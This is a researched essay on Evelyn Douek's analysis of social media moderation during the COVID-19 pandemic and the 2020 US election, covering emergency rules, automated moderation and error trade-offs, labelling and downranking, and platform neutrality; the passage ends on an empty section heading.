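# Evelyn Douek on platform moderation during COVID-19 and the changes of 2020

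## The emergency rules of March and April 2020

Content moderation means making and enforcing a platform's rules about what users may post. It includes deleting posts, suspending accounts, and milder steps such as attaching a warning label or downranking a post, which means adjusting the platform's algorithm so that fewer people see it. In the United States, private companies can set these rules largely as they like because the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech restricts only the government.

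Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar who writes about platform moderation, was a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School in 2020 and later became an assistant professor at Stanford. As COVID-19 spread and the largest platforms rewrote their rules within weeks, Douek published two early assessments of the changes, one on the legal website Lawfare on 25 March and one in The Atlantic on 18 April. Douek was mostly approving in the Lawfare article and much more worried in the Atlantic essay, but both start from the observation that the companies were openly weighing speech against other interests, something they had long preferred not to admit.

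### Moderation before 2020

In *Governing Online Speech*, a Columbia Law Review article, Douek (2021) called the platforms' early approach "posts-as-trumps". The name borrows from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who described rights as trumps and held that weighing a right against other interests in effect denies it. Platforms never went quite that far, but they put the right to publish each post above other interests and made exceptions only for limited categories such as spam or nudity. Twitter's first rules ran to 568 words, and YouTube's first moderators worked from a one-page list. Douek attributed this partly to American law, which gave the companies broad immunity for what users posted, and partly to company lawyers influenced by American ideas about speech. Categories were also convenient because a company that only sorts posts into permitted and forbidden kinds can tell its critics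 that it does not judge the worth of any particular post.

Platforms did not forbid posts merely for being false. Executives at Facebook, Twitter and YouTube all declined to be the "arbiter of truth", and Facebook allowed even Holocaust denial until October 2020. When outside fact-checkers rated a Facebook post false, the company labelled it and showed it to fewer people. In 2019, platforms likewise responded to anti-vaccine posts mostly by reducing their reach.

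There were exceptions, including one at Facebook. In *Combating COVID-19 Misinformation Across Our Apps*, Nick Clegg (2020), Facebook's head of global affairs, wrote that the company had been removing false claims likely to cause physical harm since 2018. His examples were false information about measles in Samoa, which could have worsened an outbreak, and rumours about the polio vaccine in Pakistan, which put health workers in danger. Facebook therefore already had a rule for deleting some false statements when the pandemic began, but it had used the rule sparingly and far from its home market.

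### What the platforms changed

On 16 March 2020 Facebook, Google and its subsidiary YouTube, Microsoft and its subsidiary LinkedIn, Reddit, and Twitter issued a joint statement. Each company wrote its own rules, but Bloomberg News reported in *Facebook, Microsoft, Google Team Up Against Virus Misinformation* (2020) that they had promised to fight fraud and misinformation about the virus together, promote authoritative content and share updates with government health agencies.

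Twitter's written rules went furthest. The company broadened its definition of harm to cover posts that directly contradicted guidance from public health authorities. Under the new wording, which the business news site Zawya published, users would have to delete posts that denied official advice to get people to ignore it, such as claims that social distancing did not work. The ban also covered harmless but ineffective treatments, unverified claims that might cause panic, and claims that some groups were more or less susceptible to the disease. Twitter would act without waiting for users to complain, and Twitter (2020) described enforcement "in close coordination with trusted partners, including public health authorities and governments".

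Facebook's formal rule change was smaller. From January it applied the 2018 physical-harm rule to false claims about cures, treatments, essential services and the location or severity of the outbreak, and in March it extended the rule to claims that physical distancing does not help. It continued to label conspiracy theories about the virus's origin and reduce their reach. Rosen (2020) reports in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* that Facebook put warnings on about 40 million posts in March alone, based on some 4,000 articles by fact-checkers. Facebook used software to find copies of false posts, so each article led to warnings on roughly 10,000 posts on average. By mid-April it had removed "hundreds of thousands" of posts. Labelled posts therefore outnumbered removed ones by more than forty to one, and most of what Facebook judged false stayed up.

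Smaller platforms took blunter measures. Pinterest limited every search about the coronavirus to results from recognised health organisations, so it did not have to judge individual claims, but this also excluded accurate posts from everyone else. Reddit put two forums behind a screen that users had to click through. Medium, a blogging site, removed a widely read post arguing that the world was overreacting.

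### The case for proportionality

Douek was struck in March by how few people objected to platforms removing false claims about the virus. In Lawfare's *COVID-19 and Social Media Content Moderation*, Douek noted that people more often asked why platforms that could remove these claims had been so helpless about false claims in politics. FuJo's *The Platforms' swift COVID-19 response is not the future of content moderation* (2020), a commentary by an Irish media research institute, had addressed the same question a day earlier. It pointed out that Facebook had recently refused either to fact-check or to remove political advertisements containing false claims. It predicted that the reasons for that refusal would outlast the crisis, because political truth is contested in a way that advice to wash one's hands is not. Douek similarly argued that the subject of a falsehood matters, because a false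 claim about a deadly disease can kill someone fairly directly, and removing it interferes less with the ordinary ways citizens hold politicians to account.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave a different justification. When asked on a press call why Facebook treated COVID-19 differently, he replied that "you can't yell fire in a crowded theater", the stock American phrase for speech so dangerous that free speech law does not protect it. Douek thought the phrase did not fit, because the new rules covered far more speech than that narrow exception would let a government ban. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh had suggested that punishing even outright lies about how the coronavirus spread would probably be unconstitutional. Another legal scholar, Rebecca Tushnet, recalled a court ruling that officials could not stop manufacturers from labelling their wipes "flushable", on the ground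 that flushability was "controversial". First Amendment doctrine also requires a restriction to be "narrowly tailored", catching little beyond its target, but the platforms had just warned that with their moderators at home, automated tools would take down more posts that broke no rule.

This did not make the rules wrong, since a private company may remove more speech than a government may ban. But a company that does so cannot rely on First Amendment law to defend the result. Douek then described what the companies were doing instead.

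The platforms were applying proportionality, a test that allows a limit on speech if the benefit justifies it and requires stronger reasons for greater limits. Courts in most of the world outside the United States usually decide rights cases this way. They consider what a restriction achieves and what harm it does in the circumstances, so the same sentence can deserve different treatment in a pandemic and in an ordinary year. American courts first decide which category a statement belongs to, and this largely settles the outcome. Douek linked the platforms' turn towards proportionality to what the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain calls the "Public Health Era" of internet governance, in which people consider a rule's harms and benefits as well as the speaker's rights. Douek wrote that the pandemic rules seemed to pass the test easily because the potential harm from the content was great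 and the banned category was relatively narrow.

That verdict came rather fast. "Easily" seems right for the rules against dangerous claims, but doubtful for those against harmless ones. In the 2021 article Douek stressed that proportionality is a structured series of steps, one of which is to look for the least restrictive means of reaching the goal. Platforms could label a post and leave it up, which is less restrictive than deleting it. Facebook reported that 95% of the time, people who saw its warnings did not go on to view the post, though it gave no figure for how many would have viewed it without a warning. Deletion is easy to defend for a post recommending bleach as a cure, because even one reader in twenty is too many. It is harder to defend for a harmless folk remedy, which Twitter's list also covered. One can argue that people who trust a useless cure may stop taking precautions,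 but somebody has to make that argument separately for each item on the list.

Douek's own reservation was about procedure. American judges have long distrusted balancing, and Douek cited Justice Antonin Scalia's quip that it is like asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Douek did not try to refute Scalia in the Lawfare article, but argued that if platforms are going to balance interests anyway, they should do so openly and consistently, and people outside the company need a way to contest the outcome. Corporate blog posts and press calls do not provide one, especially when the company chooses which questions to take.

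### The Bolsonaro removals

The Lawfare argument rested partly on health being a less political subject than politics. That premise came into question four days later, when Twitter removed posts by Jair Bolsonaro, the president of Brazil, on Sunday 29 March. Facebook and Instagram did the same on Monday, according to NDTV's *Facebook, Twitter, Instagram Remove Brazilian President's Video Questioning Virus Quarantine* (2020). CGTN's *Social media posts by Brazilian president removed for misinformation* (2020) reports that YouTube did too. In the videos, Bolsonaro called the anti-malaria drug hydroxychloroquine an effective treatment and encouraged an end to social distancing.

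Twitter had never before acted against one of Bolsonaro's posts, according to a report in the newspaper Folha that BuzzFeed News repeated in *Twitter Deleted Two Tweets From Brazil's President Jair Bolsonaro*. A week earlier, Twitter had deleted a post in which Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, promoted a "natural brew". Platforms normally gave heads of state more latitude than other users, on the theory that voters should see what their leaders say.

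Bolsonaro's posts clearly broke the new rules, but they also stated the president's position on the main policy question facing the country. Brazilians judging the government's handling of the epidemic had good reason to see them, although anyone who believed them might catch the virus. Distinguishing health claims from political claims does not help with a post that is both. Enforcement was also inconsistent. In 2021 Douek asked why some world leaders could recommend unproven remedies while others had their posts removed for doing the same, and cited President Trump's repeated promotion of hydroxychloroquine.

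### An emergency constitution

By mid-April Douek's emphasis had shifted from the content of the platforms' rules to the power behind them. In *The Internet's Titans Make a Power Grab*, an essay for The Atlantic, Douek (2020) compared the platforms to states under emergency rule. Constitutional lawyers use the term "emergency constitution" for rules that widen a government's powers in a crisis. About 90% of countries have explicit provisions of this kind, which typically curtail some rights and remove some checks so that the government can act quickly. On Douek's account, the big platforms had been developing something like a constitution before the pandemic, with published rules, procedures meant to keep enforcement from being arbitrary, and a limited right of appeal, but they suspended a good part of it in March.

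Douek pointed to three changes. Many companies had adopted new rules overnight, and Amazon had quietly removed dozens of books. Enforcement had become blunt because software was doing work people used to do. The major platforms had also scaled back appeals, so a user whose post was removed by mistake had less chance of getting it back. Douek granted that having a post removed carries no legal penalty, unlike being arrested for speaking in a public square, but it may do more to cut a person off from an audience, especially when everyone is at home.

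Douek described the measures as "entirely prudent" for public health and did not call for reversing them. If any emergency justified them, Douek thought, this one did. But Douek objected that the platforms' emergency powers had "no checks or constraints", whereas a state's usually come with limits. Douek asked the companies several questions that users had no means of making them answer: whether the powers were temporary, whether anyone would check that the companies used them proportionately and even-handedly, and whether the companies were collecting data on the measures' benefits and drawbacks and would let independent researchers see it.

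Twitter's press release set a loose time limit by describing the changes as in place "during this outbreak", but nobody outside Twitter had a say in when the outbreak was over. The company stopped enforcing its COVID-19 policy on 23 November 2022. The lack of data was a bigger problem. Later in 2020 Douek told Jeremy Dang, in *Emergency Measures*, an interview for a Harvard health law blog, that "we actually have no idea how effective platforms have been". The large removal figures did not show how many false posts the companies had missed or how many sound ones they had deleted by mistake. Douek also saw that this was unlikely to improve on its own, because disclosure was voluntary and a company that published more invited more criticism than one that kept quiet.

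The comparison with a state of emergency is strong on appeals, which users had in February and had largely lost by April. It is weaker on the claim that the platforms changed their minds overnight, given Facebook's 2018 rule and its 40 million labels. Douek partly conceded this in the essay, calling the emergency "just an accentuated version of the norm", because platforms always write the rules, enforce them and review their own decisions. By 2021 Douek was describing the change as dramatic in rhetoric but not truly one of substance. If that is right, the emergency framing understates the problem, because platform users had no courts or legislature to go back to, as a country does when it ends a state of emergency.

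### Whether companies can balance at all

Some contemporaries were less willing than Douek to begin by praising the platforms. In Brookings' *How to put COVID-19 content moderation into context*, Jillian York and David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called "content moderation" a euphemism for "private censorship" and found it odd that the platforms were now winning praise for doing it at scale. They also rejected the idea that the companies had ever followed the First Amendment. Most had banned nudity from the start, though American law broadly protects it, because they feared advertisers and advocacy groups. York and Greene thought platform rules come from the personal values of the staff who write them and from outside pressure, and that the pandemic was one more source of pressure.

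York and Greene gave an example of the harm a mistaken removal can do. Some months before the Egyptian uprising of January 2011, Facebook took down the page that would later call for protests, because its organisers had not used their real names. Activists had to work with an outside organisation to get it restored. York and Greene's remedies were close to Douek's. They wanted companies to publish figures on removals, notify affected users and hear appeals, as a group of academics and campaigners had proposed in the 2018 Santa Clara Principles. But they started from a different presumption. They found the new rules "understandable" and went straight on to the damage they would do, whereas Douek approved of the rules and then asked who would supervise them.

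Douek's 2021 article examined in full a more general objection behind the word "censorship", which is that platforms are poorly placed to balance speech against safety. In Douek's summary, they must attempt it with "only a hammer while wearing a blindfold". One part of the objection is that they have no mandate. Courts balance rights because a constitution gives them the task, but nobody gave it to Facebook, which owes duties to its shareholders and profits from what people post. Another part is that platforms lack the competence. Douek cited a woman in India who reported a photograph of herself in a swimming pool with a man, both fully clothed. Someone had shared it to harass her, and it was damaging in her family, but a reviewer in California would see little in the image to indicate this. The last part is that speech and safety have no common unit, a problem Justice Scalia likened to judging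 whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Even an honest and well-informed company could therefore not measure one against the other.

In March 2020 Facebook deferred to the World Health Organization on COVID-19, so it did not need the competence to judge the evidence itself. A company representative told reporters that the WHO had broad trust and a government mandate on COVID-19 that no comparable body had in other fields. Deferring also made Facebook late when the WHO was late, as happened with masks. Facebook banned advertisements for medical masks on 6 March. Many experts were recommending masks well before the WHO changed its advice in early June, but Facebook did not relax the ban until 10 June, a few days after the WHO's change.

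Douek answered the objection as a whole by saying that "the only way out is through". Every rule about speech balances competing interests, even the rules that look like simple categories. Facebook's nudity ban, for example, had gained exceptions for breastfeeding, childbirth, health and protest, each because the company judged that something else mattered more. Platforms could not avoid balancing by adopting the First Amendment as their rulebook, since spam and pornography would soon make the services unusable. Governments can outlaw some content, but they are too slow to make millions of decisions a day, and most people would not want officials making them. Breaking up the companies would not help much with this problem either, because more firms would have to judge the same posts. Douek thought that critics of balancing such as Scalia overstated both how arbitrary it is and how much certainty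 the alternatives provide.

Douek argued convincingly that somebody must balance speech against other interests, and that for most posts it will be a company. Her argument does not show that any particular balance is right, and she did not claim that it did. Proportionality does not dictate results, and a platform could apply it while giving speech a very heavy weight, so York and Greene could accept her whole argument and still hold that the platforms removed too much. Having to make a decision also does not give a company the authority to make it. For that authority, Douek relied on procedure, with companies giving reasons for their rules and users being able to challenge them. In April 2020, the platforms had just cut back that part of the system.

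## Automated moderation and the choice between errors

Appeals shrank in March 2020 because Facebook, Twitter and YouTube had sent home many of the people who would have heard them. All three relied on human reviewers, many of them contractors, and much of the work could not be done from home. According to Lawfare, some reviewers lacked the equipment, and the companies worried about the privacy of users' posts viewed outside a controlled office. Lawfare also notes that contractors at home would have had to look at violent and abusive material without proper mental health support, perhaps with children in the room. *The COVID-19 Mental Health Content Moderation Conundrum* (Gerrard, 2020) reports that Facebook agreed in May 2020 to pay $52 million to current and former moderators for psychological harm from the job.

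Software took over much of the moderation work, and all three companies warned that it would make mistakes. According to WITNESS (2020), a human rights group that tracks wrongful removals, Facebook at first did not expect users to be affected "in any noticeable way", though it said mistakes might increase. Within days, by 19 March, it was saying "we expect to make more mistakes". Users could still tell Facebook they disagreed with a removal, but it would probably not look at the post again. Facebook kept full-time employees reviewing terrorist content and human reviewers handling content about suicide and self-injury.

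Twitter and YouTube could not reduce the number of mistakes their software made, so they limited the harm to users. Twitter said its software could "sometimes lack the context that our teams bring", and promised not to suspend any account permanently on the software's decision alone. YouTube said it would remove some videos without human review, including some that broke no rule. It would therefore not issue strikes, the formal penalties that can end in the loss of a channel, unless it was highly confident that a video broke the rules.

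### Three lessons from the warnings

Douek was struck by the companies' humility in telling users what artificial intelligence could not do. When Zuckerberg first testified before Congress, in April 2018, he mentioned the technology more than thirty times and predicted that it would find most harmful content within a decade. In the Lawfare article, Douek praised the companies' new humility and drew three lessons.

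Douek argued that the companies had begun a natural experiment and should record the results. People and software had moderated together for years, and suddenly software was doing far more of it alone. Comparing the two periods could show what human reviewers had contributed, if the companies kept the data and let auditors and academics study it.

Douek also wanted legislators to remember these warnings the next time they considered a law that platforms could obey only by automating. Such laws already existed in Germany, which gave platforms 24 hours to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts, and in Australia, which required them to remove "abhorrent violent material" expeditiously. The European Commission had proposed a one-hour limit for removing terrorist content after a removal order. In the 2021 article, Douek argued that short deadlines push platforms to remove too much, although the legislators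 who set them rarely admit it.

The last and most general lesson was that anyone who designs a moderation system has to decide which kind of mistake to prefer, a decision called the error choice. A platform that makes millions of decisions a day will get some wrong, whoever or whatever makes them. It can remove or label a post that broke no rule (a false positive) or miss a post that broke one (a false negative). Douek thought the March announcements were an extreme version of a choice that platforms make with every rule. They had made a similar choice in 2019, when they gave priority to quickly removing copies of a gunman's livestream of his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand.

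### How the software fails

Platforms use two main kinds of automated tool. The first, a matching system, compares each new post with a database of material the company has already classified. It works well on exact copies but does not account for context, so it may remove terrorist footage from a news report. It can also miss altered copies. Facebook found at least 800 visually distinct versions of the Christchurch video, which users had edited to avoid detection.

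Engineers train a predictive system on examples so that it can estimate how likely an unclassified post is to break a rule. The Dangerous Speech Project, which studies speech that can lead to violence, points out that this requires clear examples, which many rules do not supply. People often discuss depression on Instagram through anonymous joke accounts, and Gerrard doubted that software alone could recognise when one of them needed urgent help. She also describes how users who promote anorexia respond to a ban on the hashtag #proana by adding a few letters to it. Douek adds that researchers have found widespread biases in language tools of this kind, and that outsiders know very little about the ones platforms use.

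With either kind of tool, someone has to decide how close a match or how high a probability is enough for removal. Companies seldom discuss this threshold in public. Douek found one exception in Cloudflare, which provides services to websites and in 2019 offered its customers a tool for detecting known images of child sexual abuse. A strict threshold would miss altered images, while a loose one would produce false reports and waste the time of the people who handle them. The most aggressive setting is therefore not automatically the best, even for material that almost everyone agrees must be removed. Cloudflare let each customer choose the threshold.

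### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts, 10,000 of which break a rule. The platform can run its software at either of two settings.

| | Cautious setting | Aggressive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Rule-breaking posts missed | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Innocent posts removed | 990 | 9,900 |
| Share of removals that are wrong | 14% | 52% |

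The aggressive setting leaves 99% of innocent posts alone, but more than half of its removals are wrong. Innocent posts outnumber violating ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrong removals. The share of removals that are wrong rises as violations get rarer. If only 1,000 of the million posts broke the rule and the error rates stayed the same, about 92% of the aggressive setting's removals would be wrong.

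Moving from cautious to aggressive catches 3,000 more rule-breaking posts but also removes 8,910 more innocent ones, or about three innocent posts for each extra rule-breaking one. The move is worthwhile only if missing a bad post does at least three times as much harm as removing a good one. Most people would accept that exchange, and probably a much worse one, for posts that recommend drinking bleach, but not for mild rudeness.

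In normal times a platform can avoid much of this dilemma by using people. It runs the software at the aggressive setting, and reviewers check the 18,900 flagged posts and clear most of those that break no rules. YouTube worked this way, and its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) reports that reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos each quarter. When the reviewers went home, YouTube could either flag only as many videos as the remaining staff could check, and miss more violations, or let the software remove videos by itself. It chose the second option and explained why.

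Douek called the choice "unusually easy", since a platform that turned its software down would soon fill with spam as well as dangerous advice. Sarah Roberts, who studies the work of moderators, thought that turning it off was "no alternative at all". This is a persuasive argument against switching the software off, but platforms could also choose intermediate settings for each type of content. YouTube did so to some extent, accepting lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in particular. Whether the companies chose well for COVID-19 claims depends on how many innocent posts they removed for each harmful one, which they did not publish.

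### The mask advertisements

Douek opened the 2021 article with Facebook's temporary ban on advertisements for medical masks, which led to both kinds of error. The ban was meant to stop people exploiting the emergency, but in April 2020 the New York Times reported that Facebook's automated systems were blocking volunteers who sewed masks for medical workers. Facebook apologised, saying that a system meant to stop the sale of masks that health workers needed had "inadvertently blocked some efforts to donate supplies". In May BuzzFeed News reported that Facebook was still earning money from scammers whose mask advertisements the same systems had missed. Facebook then investigated and banned one advertiser, ZestAds.

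Journalists treated these as two failures to enforce a rule. Douek did not dispute that they were mistakes, but argued that someone will always be able to find both kinds of mistake in any ban on this scale. It would be more useful to ask how many volunteers Facebook should be willing to block to remove most of the scammers quickly, and how many scammers it should tolerate to avoid blocking volunteers.

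This is right but incomplete, since it makes the problem look more like choosing a threshold than it was. A different threshold would have helped the volunteers or hindered the scammers, but not both. To do both, Facebook needed software that could tell a donation from a sale, or people to check the doubtful cases. A company decides how much to spend on these things, so it is partly responsible for its error rates.

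### What the companies reported for 2020

YouTube gave the clearest account of April to June 2020, the first full quarter under the new arrangements. It removed more videos than in any earlier quarter, and more than twice as many as in the previous one. Removals more than tripled in both violent extremism and child safety. YouTube acknowledged that these included more videos that broke no rule, and that the child safety removals included dares and other innocently posted videos that might endanger minors.

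Uploaders appealed against fewer than 3% of removals, but the number of appeals doubled, and the share of appealed videos that YouTube reinstated rose from 25% in the first quarter to 50% in the second. In September the Financial Times reported that YouTube was going back to human moderators.

The evidence for the other two companies is thinner. Facebook's removals of hate speech increased drastically, according to a Financial Times report that Douek cites. Twitter received reports about 12.4 million accounts in the first half of 2020 and took action against 1.9 million, but that period includes ten weeks before the change, so the totals do not isolate the change's effect.

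Replacing human moderators with software need not increase removals everywhere. Where the software is weak and a platform depends on its few remaining reviewers, it will probably miss more posts. Gerrard concluded in May 2020 that this had already happened with mental health content, at a time when more people needed help. She based this on how moderators work and had no counts of missed posts.

### What the counts leave out

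YouTube's 50% success rate for appeals covers only the videos whose owners appealed, so it is not the error rate for all removals. Out of every 1,000 removals, fewer than 30 led to an appeal and fewer than 15 to a reinstatement. Some of the owners who didn't appeal presumably knew they had broken a rule. Others may have decided that an appeal was not worth the trouble, especially as YouTube was issuing few strikes for these removals. The true share of wrongful removals could be anywhere from about 1.5% to many times that. The doubling of the success rate suggests that accuracy fell, as YouTube had said it would, but doesn't show by how much.

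False negatives are even harder to count, because a post that the system misses leads to no removal and no appeal. To estimate them, a company has to take a random sample of all posts and have people judge each post in the sample. Platforms know how to do this. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, has described staff testing proposed rules on random samples to see how many false positives they would produce.

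The figure that companies most liked to publish was the share of moderation done by software. Axios' *Coronavirus puts new stresses on Facebook's content review systems* (2020) reports that artificial intelligence accounted for nearly 89% of Facebook's removals in the first quarter, up from 80% in the previous quarter. Tech Brew (2020) gives the same 89% for hate speech only, a much narrower claim. It also reports that software flagged about half of the tweets that broke Twitter's rules, and that Jack Dorsey, Twitter's chief executive, wanted to reach 90%.

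Facebook's percentage is the share of removed posts that software found before any user complained. It does not measure accuracy. In the invented example, both settings would score 100%, although one is wrong in 14% of its removals and the other in 52%. Douek wanted regulators to audit such figures because a company can detect more posts automatically by making worse decisions.

### Inevitable error as an excuse

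If mistakes are unavoidable, a company can describe any failure as one of them. Douek raised this objection herself, drawing on Roberts's account of a "logic of opacity" in content moderation. Companies present each well-known failure as a reasonable mistake, and their secrecy prevents outsiders from examining the system that produced it.

Douek's example comes from Kenosha, Wisconsin, in August 2020, when a militia used a Facebook page to call on people to bring weapons to a protest. Facebook did not take the page down, which Zuckerberg called an "operational mistake". BuzzFeed News then revealed that users had reported the militia's event 455 times, accounting for 66% of all reports about events that day. Leaving the event up after so many reports shows a faulty system, rather than bad luck in overlooking one page among millions. Moderators had reviewed the event and decided that it broke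 no rule, so software alone was not responsible.

Douek answered that accepting error must be "the beginning of the conversation, not the end of it". Companies should state and defend the error rates they expect, and users need a reliable way to get mistakes corrected. This is a good answer in principle, but in the Kenosha case the public learned the decisive number from journalists. Until companies disclose such numbers themselves, outsiders will usually be unable to tell an unavoidable error from a negligent one, and companies will be able to keep excusing negligent errors as unavoidable.

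Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, raised a different objection in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* in 2023. She was replying to a 2022 article in which Douek had argued that reformers pay too much attention to individual posts and should look at the design of whole systems. Klonick agreed that moderation is a system but thought that this framing could undo the procedural protections that users had only recently won. She argued that individual decisions are essential parts of the system. YouTube's figures support her, because the best public evidence that its software had become less accurate came from users' appeals over their own videos. Douek's 2021 article had also called for better appeals, so she and Klonick differ mainly about which reform deserves priority.

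### The request for data

A year after asking the platforms to keep records, Douek found there was still "no meaningful data" on how well they had enforced their pandemic rules. People could read the rules and argue about whether they were proportionate, but could not find out how likely a platform was to catch a post that broke one or to remove a post that did not. Douek now wanted governments to force the largest companies to share data with researchers, and to change privacy law to allow this.

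Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company had set up as an independent body to review its moderation decisions, later made a similar request. Douek (2025), in *The Politics and Perverse Effects of the Fight Against Online Medical Misinformation*, reports that the board recommended that the company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, review its pandemic measures and publish the findings. Meta declined in 2023, saying that its resources were "best deployed to prepare for future questions and crises" and that a review would be a complex assessment "based on a limited data set".

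The first reason assumes that a company can prepare for the next crisis without knowing which of its measures worked in the last one. The second is hard to accept from Meta, which held the data. Meta also had a less public reason to be reluctant. By then critics were using individual mistakes as proof of deliberate censorship, and a full account would have given them more examples. But secrecy left the company with little to say in reply, whereas an error rate published in 2020 would have helped it show that a wrongly removed post was the kind of accident it had predicted.

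According to Douek, by January 2025 the platforms had disclosed little about their pandemic measures beyond some high-level statistics, and even less about the effects. In December 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that with hindsight "we feel that we overdid it a bit". He was conceding that Meta had made too many false positives, nearly five years after it warned users to expect them, but his remark did not include an error rate.

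## Labels, downranking and the claim of neutrality, May to December 2020

Labeling a post by mistake does less damage than deleting it by mistake, because people can still read a labeled post. Labels therefore suited companies that had just told users to expect more mistakes. Rosen reports that Facebook put warnings on about 40 million pandemic posts in March 2020 and, based on some 7,500 fact-checking articles, on about 50 million in April. Over the following months, Twitter and then Facebook extended labels from the pandemic to politics. By December, Douek was arguing that the year had shown that complete neutrality was impossible.

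### How the measures work

In *The emerging science of content labeling*, Wihbey (2020) sorts platforms' responses to bad posts into removal, reduction and information. Downranking is a form of reduction, while labels, warning screens and sharing prompts give users information or slow them down.

A label is a line of text attached to a post, usually with a link to a better source. The post stays readable, so the label works only if it changes what readers believe or makes them hesitate to share the post. A warning screen covers the post until the reader taps through it, which keeps many people who are only scrolling past from reading it.

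A feed has room for only some of the posts a user might see, so an algorithm scores them, largely by how likely the user is to react, and shows the highest scorers first. A company downranks a post by lowering its score, out of users' sight. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend?*, treats reducing a post's reach as a form of content moderation and notes that some alternatives to removal are less visible and less controversial. That is convenient for the company, but an author who doesn't know about the downranking can't contest it.

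A sharing prompt interrupts someone who has pressed the share button and asks them to read something or add a comment before the post goes out. Designers call this extra effort "friction".

Companies usually combined these tools. In evidence to the British Parliament, Facebook said that when fact-checkers rated a post false, it showed the post lower in feeds, notified people who had shared it and covered it with a warning. If the post then spread less, an outsider could not tell which of the three steps was responsible.

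### From the pandemic to the election

Twitter announced its labels for pandemic tweets on 11 May. Michigan Public (2020) reported that a warning would cover tweets that Twitter judged potentially harmful. DW lists the categories as misleading information, disputed claims and unverified claims.

On 26 May Twitter applied a fact-checking label to a subject other than COVID-19 for the first time, according to the press round-up in KFF Health News' *Twitter Adds Fact-Checking Link To Trump's Tweets*. President Trump had claimed that mail-in voting would rig the November election, and Twitter added a "get the facts" link. Within a day Zuckerberg said on Fox News that Facebook had a different policy and that technology companies should not be the arbiter of truth. He thought people deserved to hear political leaders unfiltered.

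Zuckerberg changed course in late June. PBS's *Facebook to label all rule-breaking posts* reports that Facebook would also label all posts about voting, with links to information from state and local election officials. Labelling every post on a subject, true or false, let Facebook avoid judging any of them, but by November it was labelling particular claims.

In October, Twitter (2020) published rules for the election that made labelled tweets harder to spread. Anyone who tried to retweet one first saw a prompt pointing to credible information. Twitter set stricter limits on labelled tweets that came from American political figures or American accounts with more than 100,000 followers, or that were already spreading widely. Readers had to tap through a warning to see these tweets and could share them only as quote tweets, which add a comment. Twitter also switched off likes and replies for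 them, and its algorithms did not recommend them.

Facebook's emergency changes became known as "break glass" measures, after the instruction on a fire alarm. Douek (2020) recounted in *The Year That Changed the Internet*, an essay published in The Atlantic on 28 December, that the company adjusted its ranking to favour authoritative news sources and stopped recommending political groups. Warnings and fact-checks covered more than a third of Trump's Twitter feed between the close of polls and the announcement of Joe Biden's victory. Douek wrote that the first label in May had been a watershed, and that seven months later such labels were "entirely unremarkable".

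### The claim about neutrality

Douek's essay describes how platforms extended their interventions from one subject to the next. In September Facebook and Twitter removed false claims about the cause of wildfires in the American West, though they had left alone similar claims about the Australian fires at the start of the year. The large platforms also acted against QAnon, a conspiracy theory with no clear boundary. Facebook banned Holocaust denial in October, and in December it said it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, which it had previously only labelled or downranked. Discussing the vaccine decision, Douek wrote that the pandemic had shown that "complete neutrality is impossible".

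The essay offers little argument for this, but Douek's 2021 Columbia article supplies most of the argument. The companies had presented their refusal to judge whether posts were true as a principle, then dropped it for health claims almost overnight. Once a company has shown that it can delete a dangerous falsehood, leaving the next one up is also a decision, with consequences the company can partly foresee. By Douek's account, Facebook had been weighing consequences all along, and had held back from removing anti-vaccine posts because it feared a political reaction.

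The argument about ranking is stronger, because it applies even to a company that deletes nothing. Douek quotes Jameel Jaffer, a free speech lawyer, who observed that users choose their words but Facebook "determines which speech is amplified and which is suppressed". Most feeds favour posts that attract reactions, and novelty and outrage attract them whether or not a post is true. If a platform declines to act on a false post, a formula that the company wrote to hold people's attention still determines how widely the post spreads. Detection software also depends on human judgement, since people decide what it should look for.

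Adopting a simple rule does not make a platform neutral. Before the pandemic, Facebook and Twitter both wanted to avoid judging individual political advertisements. Facebook exempted politicians' advertisements from fact-checking, whereas Twitter banned political advertising altogether. Both rules achieved that aim, but the choice between them mattered to any candidate who relied on advertising.

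This seems right about *complete* neutrality, but platforms can still limit how many judgements they make. A chronological feed involves fewer judgements than one that ranks posts by expected reactions, and a company can decide to rule on as few disputed claims as possible. Someone who wants very light moderation can accept Douek's premise and argue that light moderation is the best value judgement available.

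### Values and parties

Trump and his allies made a different accusation, that the platforms favoured Democrats. Douek's argument does not support it, because a company that has to interpret its rules can still apply the same interpretation to both parties. Showing favouritism would require evidence that a company treated similar posts differently depending on the author's party.

Counting labels or suspensions by party cannot by itself show political bias, because one side may break the rules more often. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh and colleagues, 2024) examined 9,000 politically active Twitter users from October 2020. Users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. They had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically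 balanced groups of ordinary people judged the quality. A politically neutral rule against low-quality news could therefore have produced a similar gap. The study does not prove that Twitter applied such a rule, or applied it fairly.

In mid-October the New York Post published a story based on emails said to come from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the Democratic candidate's son. Facebook downranked the story before any fact-checker had assessed it. Twitter blocked links to it, at first without explanation. It then cited its rule against posting personal information, and later changed its position under criticism. At an online discussion on 27 October, published as the Berkman Klein Center's *Election Chaos* (2020), Douek argued that platforms' departures from their stated policies had fed the claim that they were biased against conservatives. She wanted platforms to publish their rules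 and "tie themselves to a mast" by sticking to them when politicians or the public objected.

Douek gave the example of Eric Holder, a Democrat and former attorney general, who had tweeted that it was too late to vote by mail, meaning that ballots might not arrive in time. Twitter flagged the tweet as potentially misleading. Douek thought this a hard call, but preferred that Twitter apply the rule rigidly rather than guess what each politician had meant. A rigid rule meant that a sensible warning got a label suggesting it was deceptive. But outsiders can check whether a platform has followed such a rule, and without that check the platform would find it very difficult to answer a charge of favouritism.

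### A transformation or a change of rhetoric?

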